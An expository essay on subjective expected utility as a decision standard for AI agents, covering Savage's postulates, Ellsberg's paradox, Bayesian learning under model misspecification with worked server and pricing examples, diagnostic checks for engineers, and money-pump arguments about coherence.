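# Expected utility as a decision standard for AI agents under model uncertainty

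## What subjective expected utility asks of an agent

Subjective expected utility (SEU) is the standard theory of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. An agent that follows it has one probability function, which measures how likely it thinks each state of the world is, and one utility function, which measures how much it wants each outcome. For each available act, the agent multiplies the utility of the outcome in each state by the probability of that state and adds up the results. It then picks the act with the largest sum. The philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched the idea in 1926. Most economists and statisticians learn the version from the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 book.

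Savage had in mind an idealised person who can list every relevant state of the world and compute without limit. An artificial agent that repairs servers can do neither. It works from models of its surroundings, often cannot tell which model is right, and sometimes has no right model at all. Anyone deciding how such an agent should choose needs to know what subjective expected utility assumes before accepting or rejecting it.

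### States, acts and consequences

*Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) introduced the terms state, consequence and act with the example of a cook making an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and the cook must either use or waste a sixth, which lies unbroken beside it. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. The example has two states, one in which the sixth egg is good and one in which it is rotten. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person deciding, and an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state.

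| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg lost | five-egg omelet |

The cook's degree of belief that the egg is good, expressed as a number from 0 to 1, is a credence. A utility is a number for how much the cook wants a given consequence. The expected utility of an act a is then

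EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) · u(a, s)

where P(s) is the credence in state s, u(a, s) is the utility of what the act leads to in that state, and the sum runs over all the states.

Suppose a six-egg omelet is worth 10, or 9 with a saucer to wash. A five-egg omelet is worth 8, or 7.5 if the discarded egg was good, or 7 with a saucer to wash. Ruining everything is worth 0. A single number, the credence that the egg is good, represents all of the cook's doubt. At credence 0.9, the expected utility is 9.0 for the bowl, 8.8 for the saucer and 7.55 for throwing the egg away, so the cook should break it straight into the bowl. At credence 0.8, the saucer is better, at 8.6 to the bowl's 8. The cook should switch from the bowl to the saucer below 0.875, and throw the egg away unopened below 0.4.

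The utilities represent the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the usual way to measure them with three holidays. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok's utility is the chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, that the person would find exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok has utility 3/4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, but changing them doesn't affect the relative distances between utilities.

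### What Savage's theorem derives from preferences

Savage derived expected utility maximisation from preferences between acts rather than imposing it as a rule. He laid down seven postulates about these preferences and proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy them chooses as if maximising expected utility. The preferences determine a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

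Preferences between bets can reveal a person's credences. Savage imagined a man holding a brown egg and a white egg, who wins a dollar if he names one egg and it turns out to be good. If he names the brown egg, he considers it more likely to be good than the white one. Enough bets of this kind determine his numerical credences. According to *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026), the normative force of Savage's theorem is that anyone who accepts its postulates ought to act as if they held a single well-defined belief, whatever they think probability is.

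So a good deal hangs on the postulates, and two of them matter most here.

Completeness requires that, of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them, so it can't treat them as incomparable. Savage's ordering postulate pairs completeness with transitivity, which rules out circular preferences. People often defend transitivity with the money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent with circular preferences poorer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case where completeness looks doubtful: is it better for two more people to learn to read, or for two more people to reach the age of sixty? Many philosophers think that rationality constrains the judgments an agent has but doesn't require it to have one on everything. For economists who identify preference with choice, completeness holds automatically, since an agent always ends up doing something. Software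 likewise always outputs some act, but an output forced by a deadline is poor evidence that the software compared the options.

Completeness also makes probabilities precise. In SEU, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) notes, probabilities are sharp, meaning that each event has a single number. Savage was uneasy about this. His postulates imply that he could work out his own probability that the next president would be a Democrat to any number of decimal places, but he admitted that he could do so only roughly. He considered letting some pairs of acts be incomparable and guessed that this would lead nowhere, but added that only an enthusiastic exploration could settle the matter. A note in the second edition of his book mentions a "tempting" alternative, which is to use a set of probability functions instead of one.

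The other requirement is the sure-thing principle. Savage's example is a businessman who wonders whether to buy a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would, so he should buy now. The formal postulate is a bit different. If two acts have the same consequences whenever some event fails to occur, the choice between them should not depend on what those shared consequences are. The agent needs to compare only the consequences the acts would have if the event occurred.

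Savage's set-up also has less visible problems. The proof requires the agent to have preferences over every possible assignment of consequences to states, and the encyclopedia's article on decision theory points out that some of these assignments are nonsense. If "I drink lemonade in hot weather" is a consequence and "it is cold" is a state, there has to be an act that produces that consequence in that state. The sure-thing principle is also plausible only if the agent's acts don't change how likely the states are. A smoker deciding whether to quit can't use "I live to ninety" as a state, because quitting changes how likely it is. The states have to be something like facts about how the smoker's body reacts to smoke.

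### Small worlds

Savage's theory does not model time. The agent chooses once, so the theory treats a series of decisions as a single choice of a complete plan, such as breaking an egg into the bowl and, in case of disaster, having toast. Savage summed this up in the proverb "Look before you leap". Taken to its extreme, the proverb would require a person to choose one policy for the rest of life, considering every possible state of the world. Savage called that "utterly ridiculous" because nobody could come close to doing it. The task is too hard even for a picnic or a game of chess. People instead apply the theory to a small world, a simplified problem that ignores most distinctions between states. Savage had no general rule for choosing the small world and thought it a matter of judgment and experience.

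Simplifying the states also simplifies the consequences, and this can go wrong in a way that is easy to miss. Savage's Jones is choosing between a sedan and a convertible. In the small world "owning the convertible" is a sure outcome. In the larger world it is a gamble, since a convertible is worth more if Jones gets his long vacation somewhere warm. Savage showed that a small world can satisfy all seven postulates and still produce the wrong credences. The credence that comes out for an event B is

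Q(B) = P(B) · E(h − g | B) / E(h − g)

where P is the credence Jones has in the larger world, E is the expected value under P, and h and g are the utilities of the better and the worse prize. Suppose Jones thinks a warm summer exactly as likely as a cold one, and the convertible beats no car by 3 in a warm summer and by 1 in a cold one. He would rather win the convertible on a bet that the summer is warm, and his bets would reveal a credence of 0.75 where his real one is 0.5. Savage thought the danger of being fooled like this remote, but he had no workable test for it. Anyone who infers an AI agent's credences from its choices in a toy task runs the same risk.

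The economist Ken Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, thinks that modern users of the theory have forgotten the restriction. He compares them to people who use flat geometry on a round earth, where the angles of a small triangle add up to 180 degrees within measurement error but those of a large one don't. According to Binmore, Savage expected a person to make snap judgments, check them against each other across all contingencies, and revise them until they were consistent. A person can finish this checking only in a small world. In a large world, events occur whose implications the person never explored, and it may then be sensible for them to change their mind in ways they hadn't planned.

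This goes slightly beyond what Savage wrote. He ridiculed the size of the task, but he also wrote that using the larger of two worlds does no harm in principle. The practical point still holds. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, concluded more mildly that an SEU analysis is an argument by analogy. It compares the decision to a gambler's in a pure game of chance, and the analogy may or may not be a good one.

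### Ellsberg's urn

It looks weakest where nobody knows the odds. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, made the case with an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red. The other sixty are black or yellow, in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random, and each of these bets pays 1 or nothing:

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| On red | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| On black | 0 | 1 | 0 |
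| On red or yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| On black or yellow | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow. Each time they choose the bet whose chances they know, which are 30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for black or yellow. Formenti cites surveys of the experiments, which find that this pattern is robust.

No credences fit both preferences. Preferring red to black means P(red) > P(black). Preferring black or yellow to red or yellow means P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow). Yellow cancels, leaving P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first inequality. Changing the utilities does not remove the contradiction, because there are only two prizes and everyone would rather win. Neither does giving the chooser a spread of opinions about the sixty balls. Someone who thinks every number of black balls from 0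 to 60 is equally likely expects 30 of them, so they have credence 1/3 in black and should be indifferent within both pairs.

The postulate these choosers violate is the sure-thing principle. The bets on red and on black both pay 0 if the ball is yellow, and changing both of those payoffs to 1 produces the other pair of bets. Because the two bets in each pair pay the same on yellow, that payoff shouldn't affect the choice between them, but for these choosers it does.

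Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, did not think that people who violate Savage's postulates in this way are making a mistake. He described them as reasonable people whose choices are deliberate and orderly, and who don't wish to conform to the postulates. They don't expect the worst, but they act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, take such choices to violate the hypothesis that probabilities can represent a person's uncertain beliefs. Formenti defends the choices as reasonable, at least when the stakes are high enough, and reports an argument by the economists Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler that when there are no frequencies or symmetries on which to base a probability, it may be more rational to admit that the evidence doesn't determine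 one than to adopt one for the sake of coherence.

Orthodox Bayesians disagree. Savage compared flagrant departures from his postulates to slips in logic, and wrote that people call them mistakes. A few hours after posting *The Savage Theorem and the Ellsberg Paradox* on the forum LessWrong, its author reported that commenters almost unanimously called the urn choices a bias. Savage may have been more open to alternatives than some of his followers. *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, a study of his private correspondence, finds that he kept defending the postulates as a norm against Ellsberg's example but would have carefully considered a more realistic system if his critics had produced one.

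Savage's test for a postulate makes the dispute hard to settle. He asked his readers how they would react if they noticed themselves violating it. He reported that circular preferences made him uncomfortable and that he found it easy to reverse one of them. Binmore recounts that when the economist Maurice Allais caught Savage giving inconsistent answers to a different puzzle, Savage changed his answers. But people who look at the urn a second time and keep their choices have applied the same test and reached the opposite result. Savage wrote of someone who rejects the postulates because they go against personal taste, "I don't see how I could really controvert him". The urn doesn't refute the sure-thing principle, but a designer who builds the principle into an agent needs a better reason than that everybody accepts it on reflection.

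### A server with two possible faults

Consider an agent whose job is to repair servers. One has failed, and the agent has two models of the fault. A model, here and throughout, is a hypothesis that gives probabilities for what the agent will observe after each act. These two happen to be simple, because each settles how well every repair will work:

| Act | Model 1 is right | Model 2 is right |
|---|---|---|
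| Apply fix 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Apply fix 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Roll back to an earlier version | 45 | 45 |
| Leave the server alone | 25 | 25 |

The fault was there before the agent arrived, so the choice of repair doesn't change which model is right, and the case is at least a fair test of the sure-thing principle. The difficulty is that the agent can say only that p, its credence in model 1, lies between 0.3 and 0.7.

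With an exact p, the agent only has to compare expected utilities. Fix 1 has an expected utility of 100p, fix 2 has 100(1 − p), the rollback has 45 and doing nothing has 25. If p is 0.6, the agent applies fix 1, which has an expected utility of 60. If p is 0.5, the fixes tie at 50. For any p, at least one fix has an expected utility of 50 or more, so an SEU agent never rolls back.

A careful engineer might still prefer the rollback. As the credence varies from 0.3 to 0.7, the expected utility of either fix varies from 30 to 70, while the rollback's stays at 45. As with the urn, no single probability function gives the preferred option the highest expected utility, though the caution is easy to sympathise with here. Leaving the server alone is worse than the rollback under both models, so nobody should choose it. Different rules for choosing with a range of credences give different answers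 in this case.

### Four ways of not knowing

An agent can be unsure which model is right in several ways, and SEU handles some of them well. Formenti, following the economists Hansen and Marinacci, distinguishes risk, ambiguity and misspecification. For the server, it helps to separate out a fourth kind of uncertainty.

Sometimes the chances are known. If a long, reliable repair record for identical machines shows that model 1 is right in 60 per cent of such failures, then p is 0.6, and the agent knows the odds just as a gambler with a fair die does.

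Or the agent has several candidate models and good grounds for weighting them. Suppose there are two repair records, one for each supplier of the hardware. In one supplier's machines model 1 is right 30 per cent of the time, in the other's 70 per cent. The agent doesn't know who supplied this machine, but the inventory supports a credence of 3/4 in the second supplier. Its credence in model 1 is then 3/4 × 0.7 + 1/4 × 0.3 = 0.6, and it applies fix 1 just as before. In general, with weights w(m) on the models m,

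EU(a) = Σₘ w(m) Σₛ Pₘ(s) · u(a, s)

which is ordinary SEU with one averaged probability function. Not knowing which model is right is therefore no objection to SEU in itself. A prior over the models, meaning a credence in each one before further evidence arrives, deals with it.

Savage made the same point against people who hoped to express doubt about a probability by putting a second probability on top of it. He argued, crediting Max Woodbury with the observation, that the two average into a single probability, which the agent then uses just as it would have used the doubtful one. Formenti's survey of later theories describes one that avoids this result. The agent puts a prior over models, applies a function to each model's expected utility, and averages the results. If the function is concave, the agent dislikes acts whose expected utility varies a lot from model to model. If it is linear,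 the theory reduces to SEU.

Without the inventory, the agent faces ambiguity. It still has the 30 per cent and 70 per cent records, but it has no grounds for a weight of 3/4, or any other exact number, so it is left with the range from 0.3 to 0.7. Giving the two records equal weight because nothing favours either is less sound than it seems, since the result of such a rule can depend on how the possibilities are counted. Savage's example is an urn with two balls, each of them black or white. A mixed pair has probability 1/3 if the three possible contents (two white, two black, one of each) are treated as equally likely, but 1/2 if the four ways of colouring the individual balls are. Ignorance alone gives the agent no reason to prefer either count.

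Under misspecification, none of the agent's models is correct. For example, the server might have a failing power supply, which fits neither model. Both columns of the table are then wrong, and a more precise p would not correct them. Learning may not correct them either. Savage showed that if someone estimating an unknown chance from repeated trials starts out virtually certain that the true value lies outside some region, no amount of evidence will alter that opinion. Formenti treats misspecification as an attitude in which the agent does not assume that its beliefs would eventually settle on one of its models. For a designer, it is primarily a fact about the agent and its surroundings, and the bad case is an agent that has the wrong models and doesn't suspect it.

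### When the agent cannot work out what it believes

An agent can have the right model and exact credences and still not know what to do, because it can't work out what they imply. In chess, for example, the rules are fully known, but no player can trace all their consequences.

Savage's idealised person can't be uncertain about any mathematical statement that a proof could settle, and could state the ten-thousandth digit of pi on demand. Savage proposed to pretend that thinking takes no time or effort, while granting that this is "far from the truth in actual complicated situations". He also considered the more realistic approach of treating calculation as another act to decide on, but suspected that it would lead to an endless regress. The regress would arise because deciding whether to calculate also takes calculation.

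The server agent may be in this position. Perhaps it could prove that model 1 is right by spending six hours tracing the logs it already has while the server stays down. Its range from 0.3 to 0.7 would then come from unfinished thinking, and collecting more logs wouldn't narrow it. Adding more models to guard against misspecification wouldn't narrow it either, and would give the agent more to compute.

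## Checking whether the agent's models can contain the truth

A server agent whose models all leave out the power supply can't learn that the power supply has failed. Before choosing a decision rule for any agent, a designer should check whether realizability holds, meaning that the true environment is among the agent's models and has nonzero prior probability. Game theorists say that such a prior has a grain of truth. Most of the favorable results about Bayesian learning depend on this assumption, which is rarely plausible for an agent that works in the open world.

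### If one of the models is true

After each observation, a Bayesian agent multiplies its prior weight on each model by the probability of that observation under the model, then rescales the weights to add up to 1, which gives its posterior.

If the agent gives the true model a positive starting weight, however small, its predictions eventually match the truth. This follows from the merging-of-opinions theorem, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* states it for two people who start with different priors and watch the same data indefinitely. As long as the first never rules out anything that the second thinks possible, the first person's probabilities for the entire future come to match the second's. In the agent's case, the agent is the first person and the true process takes the place of the second. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*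 (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that this holds even if the environment changes over time or contains other agents that are learning.

The errors along the way are limited too. Suppose the penalty for a forecast is −ln of the probability it gave to what happened, measured in nats. If the true model starts with weight 0.01, the agent gives any sequence of events at least 0.01 times the probability the true model gives it. The agent's total penalty over its whole life therefore exceeds the true model's by at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

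These checks cover only what the agent observes under the policy it follows. Suppose the server fault keeps coming back with the same cause, and a rollback is worth 55 instead of 45. An agent that has credence 0.5 in each model and looks only one repair ahead rolls back every time, because either fix has an expected utility of 50. Both models correctly predict 55 for each rollback, so the agent's credences never change, even though one of the fixes would earn 100.

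An agent that planned further ahead would probably run an experiment here, but planning doesn't fully solve the problem. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) reports that even Bayes-optimal agents may never come to act optimally in an unknown environment.

### If none of them is

Part of the guarantee survives even if none of the agent's models is true. *Embedded World-Models*, an essay by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that the limit on prediction losses holds against any model on the agent's list, so the agent never does much worse at prediction than its best model. The essay also notes that the posterior may oscillate forever, probabilities may be miscalibrated, and estimates of averages, hidden variables and causes may be bad.

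Where the posterior goes depends on a measure called Kullback-Leibler divergence. If P is the true distribution of observations and M is a model, the divergence is

D(P‖M) = Σₒ P(o) · ln(P(o) / M(o))

where the sum runs over the possible observations o. It is the average number of nats per observation by which M's penalty exceeds the truth's. Each observation adds ln(M₁(o) / M₂(o)) to the log of the odds between two models, and on average this equals D(P‖M₂) − D(P‖M₁). However small the difference, it adds up, so the model with the lower divergence takes over. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states the result for a finite list with a single closest model, and Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a version for much larger classes.

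If two models are equally close to the truth, the posterior need not converge in any sense, as Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. For example, an agent might have two models of a fair coin, one giving heads a probability of 1/4 and the other 3/4. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the second model by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. After 10,000 flips, a lead of 100 for heads or tails is ordinary, which puts the odds at 3¹⁰⁰ to 1 in favour of one model. The agent will be virtually certain of one wrong model and, at some later time, virtually certain of the other.

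Even a single, well-behaved learning rule can keep making bad predictions indefinitely. A Bayesian who assumes that a coin has a fixed unknown bias, and that all biases are equally likely, will follow Laplace's rule of succession. After h heads in n flips, the rule gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on the next flip. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, a post introducing infra-Bayesianism (a theory of learning whose hypotheses are sets of probability functions), applies the rule to a sequence whose runs double in length. After 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads and 8 tails, the rule gives tails a probability of 11/17, or about 0.65, but the next 16 flips are all heads.

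The rule favours the wrong side for the first 5 of those 16 flips, the first 11 of the next run of 32 tails, and the first 21 of the run of 64 heads after that, so the wrong stretches get longer as data accumulates. Guessing that each flip will repeat the last one would be wrong only once per run, but no model with a fixed bias can represent that pattern.

For a decision-maker, there is a worse problem: the closest model in divergence can be the wrong one to act on. Suppose that at every step there is a true 2 per cent chance of a disaster. Model X predicts ordinary data better than model Y by 0.05 nats a step, but puts the disaster at 0.1 per cent. Model Y has the disaster right. X's penalty for its error is

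0.02 · ln(0.02 / 0.001) + 0.98 · ln(0.98 / 0.999) ≈ 0.041 nats a step

which is less than its advantage of 0.05, so the posterior goes to X. Now let the disaster cost 1,000, and let the agent buy full protection for one step at a price of 5. The protection is really worth 20. An agent that has settled on X values it at 1 and refuses.

The agent would have chosen better before it learned anything. With equal weights on X and Y, it puts the chance of disaster at 1.05 per cent, values the protection at 10.5, and buys it. It stops buying once Y's weight falls below about 21 per cent. The drift towards X is slow, about 0.009 nats a step, and random variation may hide it for thousands of steps. But by step 100,000 the agent will almost certainly believe X, even though it will have seen about 2,000 disasters and X predicted 100.

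Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, points out that the influence of the prior fades as data comes in, while the effect of a wrong model generally doesn't. He reviews several repairs. One raises each model's probabilities to a power below 1 so that the data counts for less. Here that would slow the drift to X without reversing it. Another replaces the −ln penalty with a different loss. If the agent scores each model by the loss that following it would have caused, X scores 20 a step and Y scores 5, so the weight goes to Y. This works well, but the designer has to know in advance which decisions the model is for.

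### When the agent's acts produce the data

So far, the agent's acts have not affected the data it sees, but usually an agent sees only the results of the acts it tries. In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) analyze this case for an agent with two acts and two models that uses Thompson sampling. At each step, the agent draws a model at random according to the posterior weights and acts as if that model were true.

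Take a firm that can charge a high or a low price, with these average profits, and random variation of the same size around each:

| | High price | Low price |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 4 | 3 |
| Model A | 4 | 2 |
| Model B | 1 | 3 |
| Model C | 8 | 4 |
| Model D | 5 | 7 |

A firm that has models A and B will settle on one of them permanently. The high price is best according to model A and the low price according to model B, and charging either price produces data that supports the corresponding model. Chance in the early rounds decides which model the firm settles on. If it is B, the firm charges the low price from then on and loses 1 each time, even though B's forecasts of its profits are exactly right. Economists call such an outcome self-confirming. Formenti describes the condition it meets: the agent can't tell its belief from the truth using the feedback its own behaviour generates.

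A firm that has models C and D switches between prices forever, even in a market that isn't changing. Under C, the high price is best, but charging it earns a profit of 4, which is closer to D's forecast of 5 than to C's 8, so weight moves to D. Under D, the low price is best, and charging it earns a profit of 3, which moves weight back to C. The firm charges the low price about half the time, for an average loss of 0.5 a step.

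In a third case, one model is closer to the truth under both acts, so the posterior concentrates on it. The firm then does well if the best price under that model happens to be the right one. Dai and colleagues also found that, under mild symmetry conditions, endless mixing among all the models gets harder to sustain as the number of models grows. An agent with many models will more often settle on one or a few, so steady behaviour is poor evidence that it has found the truth.

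### Why realizability fails in the open world

An agent can't give weight to every conceivable environment, so it has to start from a restricted class. The world is more complicated than any agent in it, so every model the agent can run is simpler than the world. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism, says in a remark quoted in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* that Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief" that the world has low computational complexity.

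A reader of that post objected that an agent may not need to run a model to learn that it is true. Suppose an unknown function labels networks of points, and the agent has two hypotheses: the label is either the size of the largest group in which every two points are linked, or the size of the largest group with no links. Both are very hard to compute in general, but the agent can find out which is true by asking for the label of a network in which every point is linked to every other. The objection is fair about learning in general, but it doesn't justify assuming realizability, because the example already includes the true function among the two hypotheses. Someone replied in the thread that nobody can expect to write down a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe.

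The agent is also part of the world. MIRI's *Embedded Agency* (2019) observes that a fully detailed model of the environment would have to include a fully detailed model of the agent, which would be as big as the agent itself. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) represents an agent as a program that its environment runs, and proves that such an agent is always limited relative to the environment, whatever its capacity.

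Predictions can also change what they predict. In MIRI's example, someone is mapping the final route of a road still under construction, but the builders will look at the map and deliberately build a different route, so no map can be correct.

An agent's models routinely fail to contain the truth when its environment includes other agents. Suppose two agents each choose the best policy given their beliefs about the other, and the second agent's list of policies the first might follow omits the one it actually follows. Adding that policy changes the second agent's beliefs, which may change its best policy to one missing from the first agent's list. Meulemans and colleagues explain that this can repeat indefinitely, so adding missing policies one at a time may not solve the problem.

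AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, has the same problem. It gives weight to every environment in a large class defined by computer programs, but AIXI itself is too hard to compute to belong to that class. If two AIXIs share a world, each therefore lacks a true model of it.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and also the best responses of agents who reason about the class. The construction uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult it, and randomises where a definite answer would produce a contradiction. The presence of other agents therefore doesn't make realizability impossible in principle. But an engineer can't build this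 oracle into an agent, because it is only limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce better and better approximations of its answers but can't compute how close they are.

A small agent could still have the right model. MIRI concedes that an agent might know the true physics and starting conditions of its universe but be able to work out only roughly what follows from them. Realizability would then technically hold, but the guarantees wouldn't help, because a Bayesian update requires the probability that each model gives to each observation, and the agent couldn't compute those probabilities exactly.

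### When an approximation is good enough

An agent's model can be useful without being exactly true. Engineers build bridges with physics that is slightly wrong. Similarly, if a coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, Laplace's rule gives a probability of heads that approaches 1/2. That forecast is fine for predicting the number of heads in the next hundred flips, but useless for betting on the next one.

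How accurate a model must be depends on the stakes. Suppose that, for every act, the model's probability of any event is within δ of the true one, and that utilities span a range R. The model's expected utility for each act is then off by at most δR, and the act that looks best is at most 2δR worse than the best act. For model X and the disaster, δ is 0.019 and R is 1,000, so the error can be as large as 19. The actual error is 19, the gap between 1 and 20. If the disaster lowered utility by only 10, the error would be 0.19, which would change few decisions.

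This makes the reply convincing where losses are capped and the model is accurate for every act the agent might take, including untried ones. The reply is weak where rare events cause most of the losses, because −ln penalties don't weight errors by the losses they cause. Success on short tasks is also weak evidence about long ones. Richens, Everitt and Abel proved in *General agents need world models* that an agent must learn increasingly accurate models of its environment to achieve more complex goals.

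The economist Wim Naudé draws a more sweeping conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (2023), an IZA discussion paper. Naudé argues that using expected utility as the decision theory confines AI systems to Savage's small worlds, where it is feasible to look before leaping. In Naudé's view, the AI systems of 2023, such as chatbots and search engines, all lived in small worlds, so worries about alignment are somewhat less urgent and are better described as safety issues.

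The first half of this is close to Binmore's reading of Savage, and it holds up as a claim about where the theory is justified. The second half doesn't follow, because expected utility theory doesn't prevent a company from deploying an agent in a large world, where it will keep maximising expected utility with models that don't fit. Naudé also expects learning and error correction to push AI agents towards the economist's ideal of rationality. But the agent that learned to stop buying protection was also correcting its errors by the only measure it had.

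### Signs an engineer can look for

An agent's growing confidence does not show that its models contain the truth. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2026) proves that, under priors that assume only slight misspecification, the posterior keeps concentrating on a single value even when the data shows substantial misspecification. Jewson adds that a misspecified model's credible intervals, the ranges meant to contain the true value with a stated probability, lack the coverage they would have under a correct model.

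Comparing the number of harmful events of each kind with the model's forecast is more useful than averaging a score over all the data. Over 10,000 steps, model X predicts about 10 disasters, but the log will show about 200. An average score would hide this error because X has the better average.

Another check is to compare how well the models fit under each act. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) defines the closest model separately for each act, and calls the agent's models correctly specified only if a single one matches the truth for every available act. So if one model clearly fits best on high-price data and another on low-price data, as with A and B, neither is right. A firm that has settled on one price will have recent data from only that price, so this check requires making it try the other.

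Dai and colleagues' results suggest two more tests. An agent that keeps switching policies in a stable environment may have models that undermine themselves, like C and D. An engineer can check for lock-in by running several copies of the agent from different random seeds, preferably in simulation. If the copies settle on different models and each is confident in its own, chance events early in the run determine which model the agent adopts.

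Jewson also describes sensitivity analysis, changing the model slightly to see whether the conclusions change. The tails deserve most of the attention because the −ln penalty grows without limit as a probability approaches zero, so one observation that is nearly impossible under the model can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. If deleting a single log entry changes which repair the agent chooses, its confidence in that repair is poorly justified.

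Finally, an engineer can freeze a copy of the agent and compare its prediction errors with those of the copy that keeps learning. Lewandowski and colleagues use this comparison to measure how well an agent keeps adapting. If a fixed model on the list were correct, the benefit of further learning should shrink towards zero. A gap that persists after long experience therefore suggests that the agent keeps adjusting to a world its models don't capture. The absence of a gap is harder to interpret. Deep nonlinear networks struggled to keep adapting in Lewandowski and colleagues' experiments, so a network may match its frozen copy only because it can no longer learn.

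## Arguments that a competent agent must maximise expected utility

The main defence of SEU starts from the observation that even an agent with no correct model can avoid working against itself. Its defenders argue that an agent that departs from SEU will, in some situation, end up worse off by its own preferences than it had to. Bad models may already leave the agent worse off, and incoherent choices would add a further loss for no benefit.

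The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2007, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI later compared the theorems behind it to many spotlights shining on one structure. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still gives such "coherence theorems" as one reason to model agents as maximisers of expected utility. It adds that competition may select for such agents, and that reinforcement learning, the dominant way of training AI agents, scores their actions with a numerical reward. If the argument works, a designer has no real choice of decision standard, because every alternative leads to losses.

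People who say that an agent maximises expected utility may mean three things. They may mean that it behaves as if it did, in that some probability function and some utility function make each of its choices the best one. They may mean that it computes expected utilities and picks the largest. Or they may be using expected utility as a criterion for judging its choices, however it makes them. For example, a script that always applies fix 1 to a broken server behaves as if it maximised expected utility with a credence in model 1 of at least 0.5, though it computes no expected utilities. A designer whose credence in model 1 is 0.3 would judge it a bad script, because fix 1 then has an expected utility of 30 and fix 2 has 70.

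### A money pump against circular preferences

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with a candidate for a university post in 1955. The candidate prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to a full professorship at $5,000, because it pays a lot more. They prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, because it has more prestige for slightly less money, and they prefer the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. The dean gives the candidate the full professorship, then takes a $20 bribe for each of three swaps, first to the assistant post, then to the associate post, and then back to the full professorship. The candidate ends up with the original post and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the swaps.

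A candidate who foresees the later swaps can avoid the $60 loss. They know that they would pay for the last swap, so accepting the second would leave them with the full professorship and $60 less than they started with. They would rather have the assistant post, so they stop after the first swap, having paid $20 for a post they prefer to the one they had.

Gustafsson's answer is to ask for the money first. The dean now makes up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the matter:

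1. Pay $20 and keep the full professorship.
2. Swap the full professorship for the associate post, free.
3. Swap the full professorship for the assistant post, free.

The candidate again reasons backwards. They would accept the third offer, so the second is a choice between the associate post and the assistant post, and they would accept that too. The first is therefore a choice between the full professorship minus $20 and the associate post. They pay as long as having the full professorship rather than the associate post is worth more than $20 to them. They could have kept the same contract for free by refusing every offer, but their preferences would have led them to accept the later ones. If small changes in money don't alter these preferences, a longer version of the scheme takes more than $1,000,000 from them.

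Gustafsson thinks it doesn't matter whether such a dean exists, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whom they happen to meet. A designer might care a great deal about how likely such a dean is, but circular preferences offer little benefit in a server agent, and most designers would be glad to rule them out.

### Incomplete preferences

Subjective expected utility requires much more than that preferences not be cyclic. For example, it also requires completeness. Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no money pump establishes completeness, and that AI safety researchers had overlooked this for more than a decade.

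Thornley distinguishes incomparability from indifference with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone indifferent between them would take the egg if it came with an extra dollar. Someone who can't compare them may still have no preference with the dollar added, which Thornley calls a preferential gap. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists ordinary reasons a comparison may stay unresolved, including lack of time and the amount of computation required.

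The server agent's preferences have gaps if it prefers one act to another only when that act has higher expected utility under every credence from 0.3 to 0.7. It then has no preference between the rollback, worth 45, and fix 1, worth between 30 and 70 depending on the credence. It still has no preference if a fee of 1 reduces the rollback's worth to 44.

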